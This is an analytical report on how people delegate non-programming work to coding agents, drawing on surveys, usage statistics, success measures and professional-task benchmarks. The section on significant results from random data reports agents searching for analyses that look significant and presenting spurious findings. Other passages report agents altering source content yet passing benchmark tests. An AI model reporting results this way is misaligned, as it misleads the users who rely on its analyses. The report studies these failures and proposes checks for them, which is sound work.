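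Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey ran from 23 June to 5 August and drew 30,903 valid responses. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question about AI use, 65.9% used programming assistants or agents, according to Libnanews, and 62.5% used general chat tools. Respondents could tick several kinds of tool. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% used no AI tools. The question didn't cover tasks, and it grouped agents with assistants that only suggest the next few lines of code.

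Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the survey asked about AI "in your development process" through 2025 and about AI "in your role at work" in 2026. A programmer who used an agent only to prepare budget spreadsheets should have answered no in 2025 and yes in 2026. The new wording is better suited to finding non-programming work, but the change makes comparisons between the years less reliable.

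Among survey respondents who build software in-house with AI, 74% make small scripts or automation tools, 66% make tools for their team and 54% make products for customers, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026). The survey question doesn't separate scripts that people keep from throwaway ones that clean up a dataset or rename a folder of files.

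JetBrains, which sells code editors, surveyed 28,945 developers between May and July 2026. Two news reports describe one of the results differently. ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports that more than half of employed developers use agents for at least 60% of their work tasks. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) applies the figure only to developers who already use coding agents, and only to their development tasks. If the second report is right, the question excluded office work.

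JetBrains's more detailed questions concern software. Professional developers reported that, on average, about 47% of the code they had written for work in the past month came entirely from agents, according to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026). JetBrains also asked which tasks developers would leave to AI. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) lists writing application logic, writing tests, refactoring, code review and debugging. Half of the developers would now let AI write application logic, up from 18% a year earlier. These results show that developers are willing to delegate more programming, but they don't measure whether developers delegate more of their other work.

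The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, also surveyed its readers about AI in 2026. It says the results cover the most-used tools, trends, agent use and differences by company size. These topics are mostly about tools rather than tasks.

The 2025 questionnaire from DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, has a more useful format. DORA's *Survey Questions* include how much respondents had relied on AI in the previous three months for each of several work tasks, so the answers can separate documents from code. But DORA asked about AI in general, so a report drafted in a chat window would count the same as one that an agent assembled from 40 files. Answers such as "a lot" also can't be converted into a share of sessions.

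Nearly all these questions are about work, so they leave out personal chores. Someone who uses Claude Code only to sort family photographs would truthfully tell Stack Overflow that she doesn't use agents in her work. The surveys also recruit through channels that programmers follow, so an accountant who uses Codex is unlikely to see any of them. Stack Overflow, for example, recruits mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reproduces a warning from the organisers of another survey, of 7,258 web developers, that people who already use AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

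### Managers who don't ask for management

In April 2026, Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey, which includes people who aren't programmers. It linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude from mid-May to early June. For each person, Anthropic randomly sampled up to 20 sessions across chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and it excluded anyone with fewer than five.

Managers made up 23% of respondents by self-reported occupation, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions. Sessions were classified by matching their content to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Anthropic finds the gap consistent with managers using Claude for tasks other than management.

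The size of that effect depends on managers' share of sessions. If they accounted for 23% of all sessions, and nobody else asked for management tasks, management would make up about 17% of managers' use (4 divided by 23). If they accounted for only 8%, it could make up half. Their share of sessions can't be inferred from their share of survey respondents, because managers may be more willing to answer surveys or may use Claude less than programmers do.

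So the gap is good evidence that job titles don't reliably predict what people ask for, but it only weakly supports the idea that people work outside their jobs. The matching may assign a sales manager's request for a forecast to financial analysts, even though forecasting has always been part of her job. The gap also doesn't show a move away from programming, because a manager who has Claude Code build a prototype widens it as much as one who asks for a slide deck, and the published figures combine all three products.

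About 30% of respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US jobs, and only 12% of respondents are women. The share of sessions that were in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation. A more balanced sample might therefore show less use of Claude Code, but that wouldn't show what people use it for.

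Anthropic also asked respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and they gave higher figures than its usage data for their occupations would suggest. The company concludes that people use AI for more than its measures capture. But the question was about what AI can do, so the answers don't establish this on their own. A lawyer might believe that an agent could summarise all her case files even if she has never given it one.

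The survey's design is more valuable than these first results because respondents stated their occupations. Anthropic could use their answers to test how often its Claude Code classifier infers the right occupation. It could also report the strict count separately for programmers and everyone else to show who does the non-programming work.

### What an independent check would need

The hardest part of an independent check is getting a sample that includes people who never publish code. Anthropic and OpenAI have the sessions, so the most direct check would be for outside researchers to randomly sample them on the companies' secure systems, with users' consent, and publish only totals. The sample should include the automated runs and code-editor sessions that Anthropic left out, as well as sessions from Cowork and ChatGPT Work.

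If the true share is 13%, a random sample of about 1,100 sessions is enough to estimate it to within two percentage points, provided that not too many come from the same people. The researchers would also need to reread sessions that the classifier had put under other headings. Suppose they reread 500 of these and found that 25 were analysis or prose. That is 5% of a group containing 87% of all sessions, so the classifier would have missed analysis or prose in about 4% of all sessions.

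Readers of a transcript can't always tell what the user wanted. Users are the best source for this, and they could answer a short question at the end of a session about what they meant to keep: a program, a working system, a document or table, or just an answer.

Researchers without access to the companies' systems could ask a panel recruited from the general public the same question about the last job each person gave to a coding agent. To estimate the share of work rather than the share of users, they would also have to ask how many jobs each person gives to an agent in a week.

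## How are data, documents, systems, web pages and personal chores handed over?

In all five kinds of work, the user gives the agent access to files, a computer or a website and describes the result they want. The agent looks at a small part of the material, writes a command or script, runs it and adjusts it until the output looks right. The five kinds differ mainly in what the user gets back, how mistakes show up and where the work appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's statistics.

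| Kind of work | What the user supplies | What comes back | Claude Code work mode | Codex task labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tables or access to a database, and a question | A figure, a chart or a cleaned table | Analysing data | Data queries, interpretation, processing, labelling |
| Documents | Source files, often with an example to follow | A report, spreadsheet or slide deck | Communicating, or analysing data | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs |
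| Running systems | Access to a machine, and a goal or a symptom | A working system | Operating software | Environment configuration, job management, production monitoring |
| Web scraping | Web addresses and a list of what to collect | A table, or a program that keeps filling one | None of its own | None of its own |
| Personal chores | A folder, an account or a standing instruction | Rearranged files or a finished errand | None of its own | None of its own |

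Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the people named in accounts of this work, and the reported time savings are generally the users' own estimates. These accounts are good evidence of how people hand work over, but weak evidence of how often it goes well.

### Data analysis

A shop manager who wants to know which region's customers spend the most might give the agent a file of orders and a file of customers. The agent reads the column names and a few rows, then looks for blank cells, duplicate rows and dates in mixed formats. After cleaning these up, it writes a query or a short script that matches each order to a customer, adds up the sales by region and prints the result. If the manager asks why sales are so high in the north, the agent can split the total by month or product, but the data may not show the reason, such as a rival shop closing.

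In *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a collection of interviews with its own staff, Anthropic reports that its data infrastructure team showed finance staff how to write their routine in a plain text file. The file listed the dashboard to query, the further queries to run, and the required output, an Excel file. Claude Code then carried out the whole routine and asked for any missing information, such as dates. The finance staff had no coding experience, but they knew the procedure, which an agent can't work out from the database alone.

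Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions gives a similar, hypothetical example. An accountant who has never used Python tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. Anthropic would rate her an expert at that task.

Other companies may find the finance team's success harder to copy. A data team taught the finance staff, and Anthropic's designers advise colleagues who don't program to get an engineer's help with the initial setup. In another study, Anthropic acknowledges that its engineers are in a privileged position, with early access to new tools.

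For sensitive data, the data infrastructure team recommends connecting Claude Code to the database through an MCP server instead of letting it use the database's own command-line program, so that the team can control more closely what the agent sees.

The most troublesome mistakes in data analysis produce no error message. For example, a join, which matches two tables by a shared column, can lose or repeat rows. Suppose the shop had 1,000 orders worth £50,000. Registered customers spent £24,000 in the south and £20,000 in the north. The other £6,000 came from 100 orders by guests, who have no customer record. Of the northern total, £5,000 came from 100 orders by customers who are listed twice in the customer file because they changed address.

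A common type of join keeps only the orders that match a customer and creates one row for every match, so the guests' orders disappear and the 100 orders from the northern customers appear twice.

| | Correct sales | Sales after the join |
|---|---|---|
| South | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| North | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| Region unknown | £6,000 | Missing |
| **Total** | **£50,000** | **£49,000** |
| **Rows** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

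The north now seems to be ahead of the south. The total is only 2% too low, and the number of rows is right because the 100 missing rows and the 100 extra ones cancel out. To find the mistake, someone has to count the orders without a customer and check whether any order number appears twice.

Filters can also fail without warning. If the manager wants to leave out cancelled orders, and the file has "cancelled" in some rows and "canceled" in others, a script that checks for only one spelling will keep the orders marked with the other spelling.

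A team at Anthropic had a better experience when it used Cowork on figures that didn't match. After a reorganisation of the sales team, marketing's numbers no longer agreed with those of sales. According to Anthropic, Claude pointed out the gap and asked how to handle it. But Claude had two sets of figures to compare, whereas the shop manager has only one, so nothing in the result would prompt the agent to ask.

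Labelling makes up most of the data analysis that knowledge workers do in Codex. The user supplies the categories and preferably some examples. To label 10,000 customer comments, the agent can write a script that looks for keywords. The script is quick and applies the same rule to every comment, but it might label "not happy with the delivery" as praise because the comment contains "happy". The model can instead read every comment itself, which avoids such mistakes, but it has to work in batches and may label similar comments differently from one batch to the next. A user can estimate the error rate by labelling 100 random comments by hand and comparing those labels with the agent's.

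Data analysis can also become programming even when the user's question stays the same. Anthropic's data scientists used to study their models in throwaway notebooks, which mix code and charts. They now have Claude Code build reusable dashboards, although they have little experience with the programming languages involved. Dashboards count as software, so as they become easier to build, the strict count of non-programming work may include less data analysis even if people do just as much of it.

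### Documents

Extracting data from documents usually follows the same steps as the invoice job. OpenAI's label for PDFs applies only when a PDF is the main product or object of the work. A request for a table made from 200 PDFs will more likely be labeled as spreadsheets or data processing. The strict count includes all of these labels.

To write a report or a slide deck, the agent gathers facts from the source files, drafts the text and writes a script that puts the text and charts into a Word or PowerPoint file. Giving the agent an earlier document helps a lot because it shows the length, tone and layout the user expects. Anthropic's security engineers give Claude Code writing samples and formatting preferences so that they can use the results directly in Slack or Google Docs.

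The marketing operations team that noticed the mismatch with sales uses Cowork to draft a weekly report of key figures and suggested areas of focus. Ian, a team member, reviews the draft, decides what to emphasise that week, such as a product launch or a sales priority, and tells Claude to add details and examples. At the turn of the quarter, he gives Claude the quarterly review and tells it to lead with the plans for the quarter. Claude then makes a slide for the company's leaders from the same data and text, and follow-up work goes into the team's task manager.

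Austin Lau, another marketer at Anthropic, had never written code and had to look up how to open a terminal when Claude Code came out (Anthropic, 2026). He later built a workflow for writing ads, presumably the same one described in the staff interviews. That workflow reads a table of hundreds of existing ads and their results, picks out the weak ones and writes replacements. One agent writes headlines of up to 30 characters and another writes descriptions of up to 90.

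Anthropic's two accounts give very different time savings. In the staff interviews, the time to write ads fell from two hours to 15 minutes, a factor of eight. In the later article, the time to make ads fell from 30 minutes to 30 seconds, a factor of 60. The figures may refer to different parts of the job or different versions of the workflow, but neither is a reliable estimate of how much time an agent saves on ads.

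The same marketing team also had Claude Code build a plugin for Figma, a design program. The plugin makes up to 100 versions of an image ad by swapping the text. A classifier might put a session spent on the plugin under building and a session spent on the ads under prose, although both serve the same campaign.

Mistakes in documents often look plausible. A German invoice may write 1,250 euros as 1.250,00. A script that expects English number formats may read this as 1.25, and a spreadsheet will accept that value without showing an error. If the invoice also lists individual items, the agent can catch the mistake by checking that they add up to the total. In a report, when someone corrects a figure after the first draft, the agent may update the table but leave the old number in a sentence two pages later.

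### Running systems

A user who hands over a system gives the agent access, such as a server login, and either a goal ("install something to back up our photos") or a symptom ("the website is slow"). The agent checks the free disk space, the running programs and the logs (files where programs record what they do). It guesses the cause, tests the guess with another command, changes a setting or restarts a program, and then checks again. Often the only result is that something works, with no document or table to read.

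Anthropic's data infrastructure team used Claude Code when its Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that share the work of running programs, could no longer start new ones. The team gave Claude Code screenshots of its monitoring dashboards, and Claude Code guided them through Google Cloud's menus until they found a warning that the cluster had run out of network addresses. It then gave them the exact commands to add more, so they didn't need a networking specialist.

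That case involved no programming, so it illustrates why the broad count includes operating software. But many requests for the same kind of work come from people who are writing programs.

| Request | Part of making software? |
|---|---|
| "Set up a database on my laptop so I can test my app" | Yes |
| "Put my new app online" | Yes |
| "Set up the office's new file server" | No |
| "Find out why the payroll export didn't run last night" | No |
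| "Find out why the shop has been slow since yesterday's update" | Partly, because the answer may be a bug to fix |

A simple test is whether the user needs the system to work on their own program. Anthropic's work mode and OpenAI's labels record the activity but not the reason for it, so the first four requests could all count as operations. In Anthropic's sample, operating software makes up 17 of the 30 percentage points in the broad count. If half of that work serves software the user is writing, the broad count falls to 21.5%. If three quarters does, it falls to about 17%, not much more than the strict count.

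The broad count excludes some administration. Anthropic's security engineers paste the plan for an infrastructure change into Claude Code before approving it, and ask what the change will do and whether they will regret approving it. A classifier would probably label this as understanding a system, which neither count includes.

For recurring work, the agent can write a script and add it to the computer's scheduler, which then runs it every night without a language model, or it can do the job itself each time. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* describe tasks that run in the cloud on a schedule or when another program or a GitHub event triggers them. Anthropic says a feature called channels also lets outside events reach a session that is already open, so Claude can react while the user is away.

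A script that searches a server's logs for failed logins takes very little computing power and applies the same rule every night, but it may stop finding them after an update changes the log's wording. An agent would probably cope with the new wording, but it might judge the same entry differently from one night to the next. Anthropic's sample excludes automated runs, so the 17% leaves out most of the monitoring of this kind that Claude Code does by itself.

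The data infrastructure team also has Claude Code look for anomalies in more data than people could review by hand, such as 200 dashboards. False alarms could limit the benefit. If the agent wrongly flags 2% of the dashboards each day, someone has to investigate four false alarms a day.

In troubleshooting, the typical mistake is to remove a symptom but leave its cause. Deleting old logs will get a database running again after a full disk has stopped it, but the disk will soon refill if a faulty program keeps writing to it. Success messages can also mislead. A nightly backup may finish without errors even though it copied an empty folder, so restoring a file from the backup is a better test than reading its log.

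### Web pages

Web scraping means using a program to collect data from web pages. The user lists the sites and the items to collect, such as the rent, size and address of every flat to let in Leeds. A careful agent first checks whether each site's rules allow automated collection and whether the site offers the same data as a download. To scrape a site, the agent downloads one page and searches its HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page, to find where each item appears. It then writes a script, tries it on a few pages and runs it on the rest, preferably with pauses so that it doesn't overload the site. Some pages load their listings only after they open, and for those the script has to control a real browser.

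Claude Code's nine work modes don't include scraping, and neither do the task labels that Johnston and colleagues published for Codex. Judging by their descriptions of the labels, a single project to collect rental listings could fall under five different ones:

| Request | Likely Codex label | Counts as non-programming? |
|---|---|---|
| "Which sites list flats in Leeds?" | Web search | Strict and broad counts |
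| "Log in to this one and save the flats I've bookmarked" | Browser actions | Strict and broad counts |
| "Build a service that collects new listings from the others" | Backend features | No |
| "Remove duplicates and convert weekly rents to monthly" | Data processing | Strict and broad counts |
| "Run the collection every morning" | Job management | Broad count only |

Anthropic's classifier might label a Claude Code session containing all five requests as building if the service seemed to be the user's aim, or as data analysis if the table did.

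Adding up the five labels wouldn't give the share of scraping, because each includes a lot of other work. "Web search" covers any question about current events or travel options, and "backend features" covers most programming for servers. The share of scraping is unknown for both products, and it could double without visibly changing any published figure if other work under the same labels declined.

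Records of the agent's actions can also miss scraping. In SWE-chat, the public collection of coding-agent sessions, few of the agents' actions fetched web pages directly. But an agent can start a scraper that visits 10,000 pages with one ordinary command to run a script, and a count of actions would not distinguish that command from any other. To find scraping regardless of how a session is labeled, researchers could have the classifier check separately, for every session, whether the agent or a program it wrote collected data from several web pages.

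GroundVue, one of OpenAI's examples of such work, makes public meetings searchable so that governments can learn from one another. The information is scattered across videos, websites and local platforms belonging to about 90,000 government bodies. According to OpenAI, GroundVue uses Codex to find hard-to-reach public sources and to build systems that continuously collect and organise them.

Finding the sources is research, so it belongs in the strict count. The collection systems are software, and OpenAI's classifier would probably label requests to build them as backend features. A count of only the non-programming categories would therefore miss much of this project, even though its purpose is to produce a searchable record of meetings.

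GroundVue needs programs because of the scale of the work. If a person spent ten minutes checking each of 90,000 government bodies for new records, one round would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. OpenAI says tasks that once took days or weeks now take minutes, but it doesn't specify the tasks or say how many government bodies GroundVue covers so far. Help Net Security writes that the company uses Codex to make meetings from roughly 90,000 bodies searchable, which sounds as if the collection were already complete.

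Scrapers tend to fail by leaving things out. If a council's website shows 20 meetings per page and the script never follows the link to the next page, the table will contain 20 correct entries for that council but omit all its older meetings. A table with exactly 20 meetings for every council strongly suggests this error, but only someone who checks the counts will notice. A change in a site's layout can also make a working scraper start saving blank fields months later.

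### Personal chores

Personal work ranges from sorting files to managing money, and much of it resembles office work on a smaller scale. To organise a folder of family photos, the user supplies the folder and a rule, such as one subfolder for each year and trip. The agent lists the files, reads the dates the camera saved in them, proposes a structure and moves the photos once the user agrees. Mistakes typically come from missing information. For example, photos sent through a messaging app have often lost their original date, so the agent may use the download date and file a 2019 wedding under 2026.

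It isn't clear how Anthropic or OpenAI would classify such a job. None of Anthropic's work modes fits it well. OpenAI wrote its task labels mainly for work, so a classifier might label it as multimedia assets, data processing or "other", which the published task shares leave out.

Their personas give a better idea of what personal users want. Among individual accounts, about 2% of Codex users mainly ask for help with hobbies and creative projects. About 1% each mainly ask for help with personal finance, entertainment or teaching themselves something, and 0.7% with household administration.

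Requests for help with personal finances probably vary with the time of year. Anthropic reports that tax-related requests to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. OpenAI's personas are based on requests from the 30 days before 11 June, after most Americans had filed their taxes. A sample from early April might have found more people using Codex for personal finance.

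### Claude Code at weekends

Anthropic's weekend figures are the best evidence of what people do with Claude Code in their own time. The share of personal use rises at weekends in Claude Code, as it does in chat and Cowork, but from a lower level. The subjects that gain the most are AI agent design, gaming and quantitative trading (buying and selling investments by rules a program can apply).

Some of this work is programming, but someone who asks how a trading rule would have performed over the past ten years wants an answer, so that request is data analysis. The groups are based on the subject of a request, not its result, so they don't show how much of the weekend work is programming and how much is data analysis. A larger share at the weekend also doesn't necessarily mean more requests, because people do less paid work then.

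The typical mistake with trading rules is to test them on information that wasn't available at the time of the trade. If the agent uses a day's closing price to decide whether to buy that morning, the rule will seem far more profitable than it is. Another mistake is to test a rule only on companies that still exist, which leaves out investments that lost all their value.

### Errands and recurring jobs

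Some chores happen entirely on websites. *Claude Code #4*, a roundup of what people do with Claude Code and related tools, describes how a user called Ado cancelled all his recurring Amazon orders through Claude for Chrome, which works inside the browser. Another user pointed out that a dedicated browser extension could do this more efficiently. The roundup says an extension makes sense for someone who does this often, but that it is a pleasure not to have to choose and install a new tool for every job. That convenience may explain why people give agents many small errands that would never justify writing a program. A count of Claude Code sessions would miss Ado's errand because it happened in the browser.

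More preparation is worthwhile when a job recurs. Taiyo Inoue, the mathematics professor, uses Codex scripts to keep his course pages up to date. The estimated saving of four or five hours a week would total 60 to 75 hours over a 15-week term. OpenAI reports that he has used the time to redesign his classes around solving problems together. It doesn't say whether the estimate accounts for the time he spends writing instructions and checking the results.

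Scripts like these can create duplicates when someone runs them twice. If the connection fails after a script has posted 12 of 20 announcements, running it again from the start will post those 12 a second time. A better script checks which announcements already exist before posting. A user who doesn't program may not think to ask for this check until students complain about repeated announcements.

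When the agent does a recurring job itself, it also needs a record of how the user wants it done. Claude Code can save notes based on the user's corrections and load them in later sessions, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file. If someone explains in March that the window cleaner belongs under household costs, the agent may file the payment correctly in April. The notes can also preserve a mistake, for instance if the agent records a one-month exception as a general rule.

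OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, use a browser and carry out jobs on a schedule, so a user can ask it from a phone to sort the morning's email or watch for a cheaper train ticket. Users choose which company's model it runs on, but even when they choose Claude, these chores are missing from Anthropic's Claude Code sample.

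## Does the delegated work succeed, and can the user check it?

Most Claude Code sessions that produce code achieve at least part of what the user wanted. The evidence of success is weaker for reports, spreadsheets and analyses, because such work rarely leaves the kind of proof used in Anthropic's study. In a test by Google DeepMind, four leading models met roughly 70% of the requirements of demanding professional tasks, so users still have a lot to check, though they can do much of it without reading code.

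### How Anthropic measures success

A classifier labels each session a success, partial success or failure based on its transcript, because Anthropic can't see what happens afterward or ask users whether they got what they wanted. Another classifier rates the evidence of success. Hard evidence includes passing tests, commits that match the request and the user's explicit confirmation. A "verified success" needs a success label and at least one piece of hard evidence. The success rates leave out sessions with no clear goal.

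| Measure | Software occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | About 30% | About 26% |
| Verified success, sessions that produce code | 34% | 29% |
| At least partial success, sessions that produce code | 89% | 88% |

A session produces code if it adds or changes at least one line, so the job with the 200 invoices would count.

The 55% of sessions in the gap between 34% and 89% did not all go badly, since they include some that partly succeeded and others that fully succeeded but left no hard evidence.

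In code-producing sessions, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a verified success rate within seven percentage points of that for software occupations. Managers did slightly better. Anthropic suggests that managing people may help with directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for, which would raise their measured rate even if their results were no better.

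### The evidence a memo doesn't leave

A memo has no tests to pass and usually involves no commit, so often only the user's confirmation can verify that it succeeded. Suppose an agent fixes 100 bugs and writes 100 memos, and 85 of each turn out well. If 40% of the good fixes leave hard evidence, but users say they are happy after only 15% of the good memos, the verified success rate is 34% for the fixes and about 13% for the memos.

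Anthropic's rates differ in the same direction. Verified success is lower across all sessions than in those that produce code, so it must be lower still in sessions that don't. If 60% of sessions produced code, for example, the rate in the other 40% would be about 24% for software occupations and 21.5% for everyone else. Sessions without code may fail more often, or they may only leave less evidence of success. Anthropic's article gives success rates by expertise and occupation, not by work mode, so the 26% for people outside software isn't a success rate for analysis and prose.

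A user may also confirm a result that is wrong. The shop manager whose table wrongly puts the north ahead of the south might thank the agent for it, and the session would then count as a verified success.

Judging success from a transcript is difficult even for programming. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, which tests AI systems, used a model to estimate how long the work in coding-agent transcripts would have taken a person. For 34 samples, the model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates. But METR's researcher had not explicitly checked whether the model could tell successful parts of a job from failed ones.

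Average success rates can also hide lower success on harder jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of a million chats and a million API transcripts from November 2025, in which success fell as the work became more complex. Newer models may do better, but someone with a large reconciliation job still shouldn't expect the average rate.

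### Knowing the subject

Anthropic's classifier also rates how well each user seems to know the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It bases this rating on how precise the instructions are, what the user asks Claude to verify, and whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. Sessions count as "troubled" if they contain strong signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or complaints.

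| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success in troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

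Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. A bookkeeper with a working knowledge of reconciliation would therefore get most of the benefit, even if she had never programmed.

Experts might choose easier work, so Anthropic compared sessions in the same work mode, price band, month and subject, and separated software occupations from others. Experts' troubled sessions were also worth about twice as much as novices', which suggests that experts get stuck on harder problems.

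These controls can't rule out bias from rating both expertise and success on the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run a test looks more expert, and if the test passes, it also provides the hard evidence for a verified success. Part of the rise from 15% to around 30% could therefore come from how Anthropic measures it. The difference in partial success doesn't depend on tests, but a session that goes wrong may still make its user look like a novice. Anthropic could reduce this problem by rating expertise from the opening request alone.

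The abandonment figure is an especially poor measure for office work, because Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it fails and nobody has written any code. The figure may therefore include someone who spent an afternoon on a report that never worked out, but not someone who gave up five minutes after the agent wrote a script.

### Who decides what

In an average session, users make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The average prompt leads to about ten actions, so a typical session with four prompts involves around 40.

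Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Most of that difference seems to reflect the kinds of work they do. After Anthropic controlled for work mode, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much text, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times without the controls.

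In data analysis, the division between planning and execution gives users less control than the 70% figure suggests. The shop manager planned the comparison of sales by region, but the agent chose how to match orders to customers when executing it, and that choice put the wrong region first.

### Significant results from random data

An analysis can also mislead when the agent carries out every step correctly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Four leading agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. A single valid test chosen in advance would do so only 5% of the time.

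The problem comes from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. If an agent tries 20 independent comparisons on random data, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Reading the final script may not reveal this, because it may contain only the comparison the agent kept.

Telling an agent to be careful may not be enough either. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Agents also tried to correct their results for the number of analyses they had considered, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of analyses depended on the data.

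An agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found, so Gunsilius and his co-authors' solution is to rerun it on many subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose it does so in 20% of all subsamples, but in 40% of those where the result looks at least as strong as the original. The agent is then twice as likely as usual to choose the analysis when the result looks that strong, so the correction doubles a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.) In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%.

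The method requires many agent runs and assumes that the user didn't change the request after seeing results. A simpler precaution is to decide on the question, the group and the analysis method before the agent opens the data. A user who wants the agent to explore can hold back half of the data and test any finding on that half.

The request for a compelling finding encouraged the agents to search for one, so these rates don't apply to someone who asks for total sales by region. They matter most for research. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents.

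### Tests on professional tasks

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on 200 tasks from 83 occupations. The tasks resemble the work of an architect or a financial analyst. Each comes with two to 45 files, such as floor plans, charts and contracts, and most require a finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Experts wrote an average of 71 requirements per task and weighted them by importance.

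| Model | All requirements met | Harder requirements met | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.3% | 56.6% | 83 | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.9% | 54.3% | 29 | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0% | 53.0% | 34 | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.3% | 50.2% | 19 | $6.03 |

The harder requirements are those that at least one of four older models did not reliably meet. The top three models' scores on these requirements differ so little that the gaps could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, but they used a grader from OpenAI. In a check on 50 tasks, the grader agreed with human experts on 96.2% of judgements. It passed wrong work slightly more often than it failed correct work, which would make the scores about one point too high.

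At the measured rates, almost every deliverable probably needs some correction, although the missing item might be anything from a label to the main conclusion. A score of 73% therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the deliverables are ready to use. Even if a model met each of 71 requirements 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, only about half of its deliverables would be flawless.

The test differs from everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. All four models ran in the same simple harness, not in their makers' products, and they had to finish without human help. Singh and colleagues also chose tasks that depend on reading images. Gemini 4 Carbon met 88% of the requirements on GDPval, an older set of professional tasks that rely mainly on spreadsheets and readable text, so ordinary office work may go better than the table suggests.

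Singh and colleagues observed that agents, shaped by code-centred training, tend to convert documents to plain text even when they could view the page. When the researchers removed the image-viewing tool, Gemini wrote its own image-analysis scripts and its overall score fell by less than five points, but the scripts failed badly on photographs and medical scans. Users with scanned invoices or annotated drawings might want to ask the agent to view the pages as images.

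### An exam in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

*Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 200 practical tasks from a Chinese national computer exam. Software awarded points for details such as fonts, formulas and slide animations.

| Agent and model | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 66.3% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
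| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 67.0% | 68.8% |

Newer models have since replaced both. For comparison, solutions that exam candidates had shared online scored 95.5%. The pass mark is 60% for the full exam, which also includes multiple-choice questions.

The agents' code ran without errors in 98% to 99% of tasks, yet they missed about a third to a half of the points. A message that everything ran successfully is therefore poor evidence that a document is right. Codex lost most of its points by getting the details of an operation wrong, such as a colour or a chart layout, rather than by skipping the operation. Some of these mistakes would hardly matter at work. For example, an agent may lose points for building a footer by hand instead of using Word's built-in template, even though the page looks fine to readers.

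An agent can also score highly despite making serious mistakes. Hua (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, found that three benchmarks grade less than their tasks require. In 13 tasks, an agent could change established content from the source data and still pass every test. A user who only checks whether the requested chart is there could miss the same mistake.

### What users can check without reading code

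Business spreadsheets are often too large to check cell by cell. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a set of 321 business tasks, the average task involves nearly 12 worksheets and changes to about 594 cells. Users can instead run a few checks for likely mistakes.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare totals and counts with a figure from elsewhere | Missing or repeated records | Errors that cancel out, or amounts in the wrong group |
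| Trace a sample of entries back to the source files | Misread dates and amounts | Rare errors |
| Open the sources behind the main claims | Invented or outdated facts | Important sources that the agent never found |
| Get the same answer by another method | Errors in one script | A wrong assumption behind both methods |
| Compare the new file with the original | Unrequested changes | Errors that were already there |

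The shop manager could compare the agent's £49,000 with the £50,000 in the till records and find the faulty match. The comparison works because the £50,000 comes from outside the agent's analysis. If the agent calculates a "control total" from the table it has already damaged, the two figures will agree.

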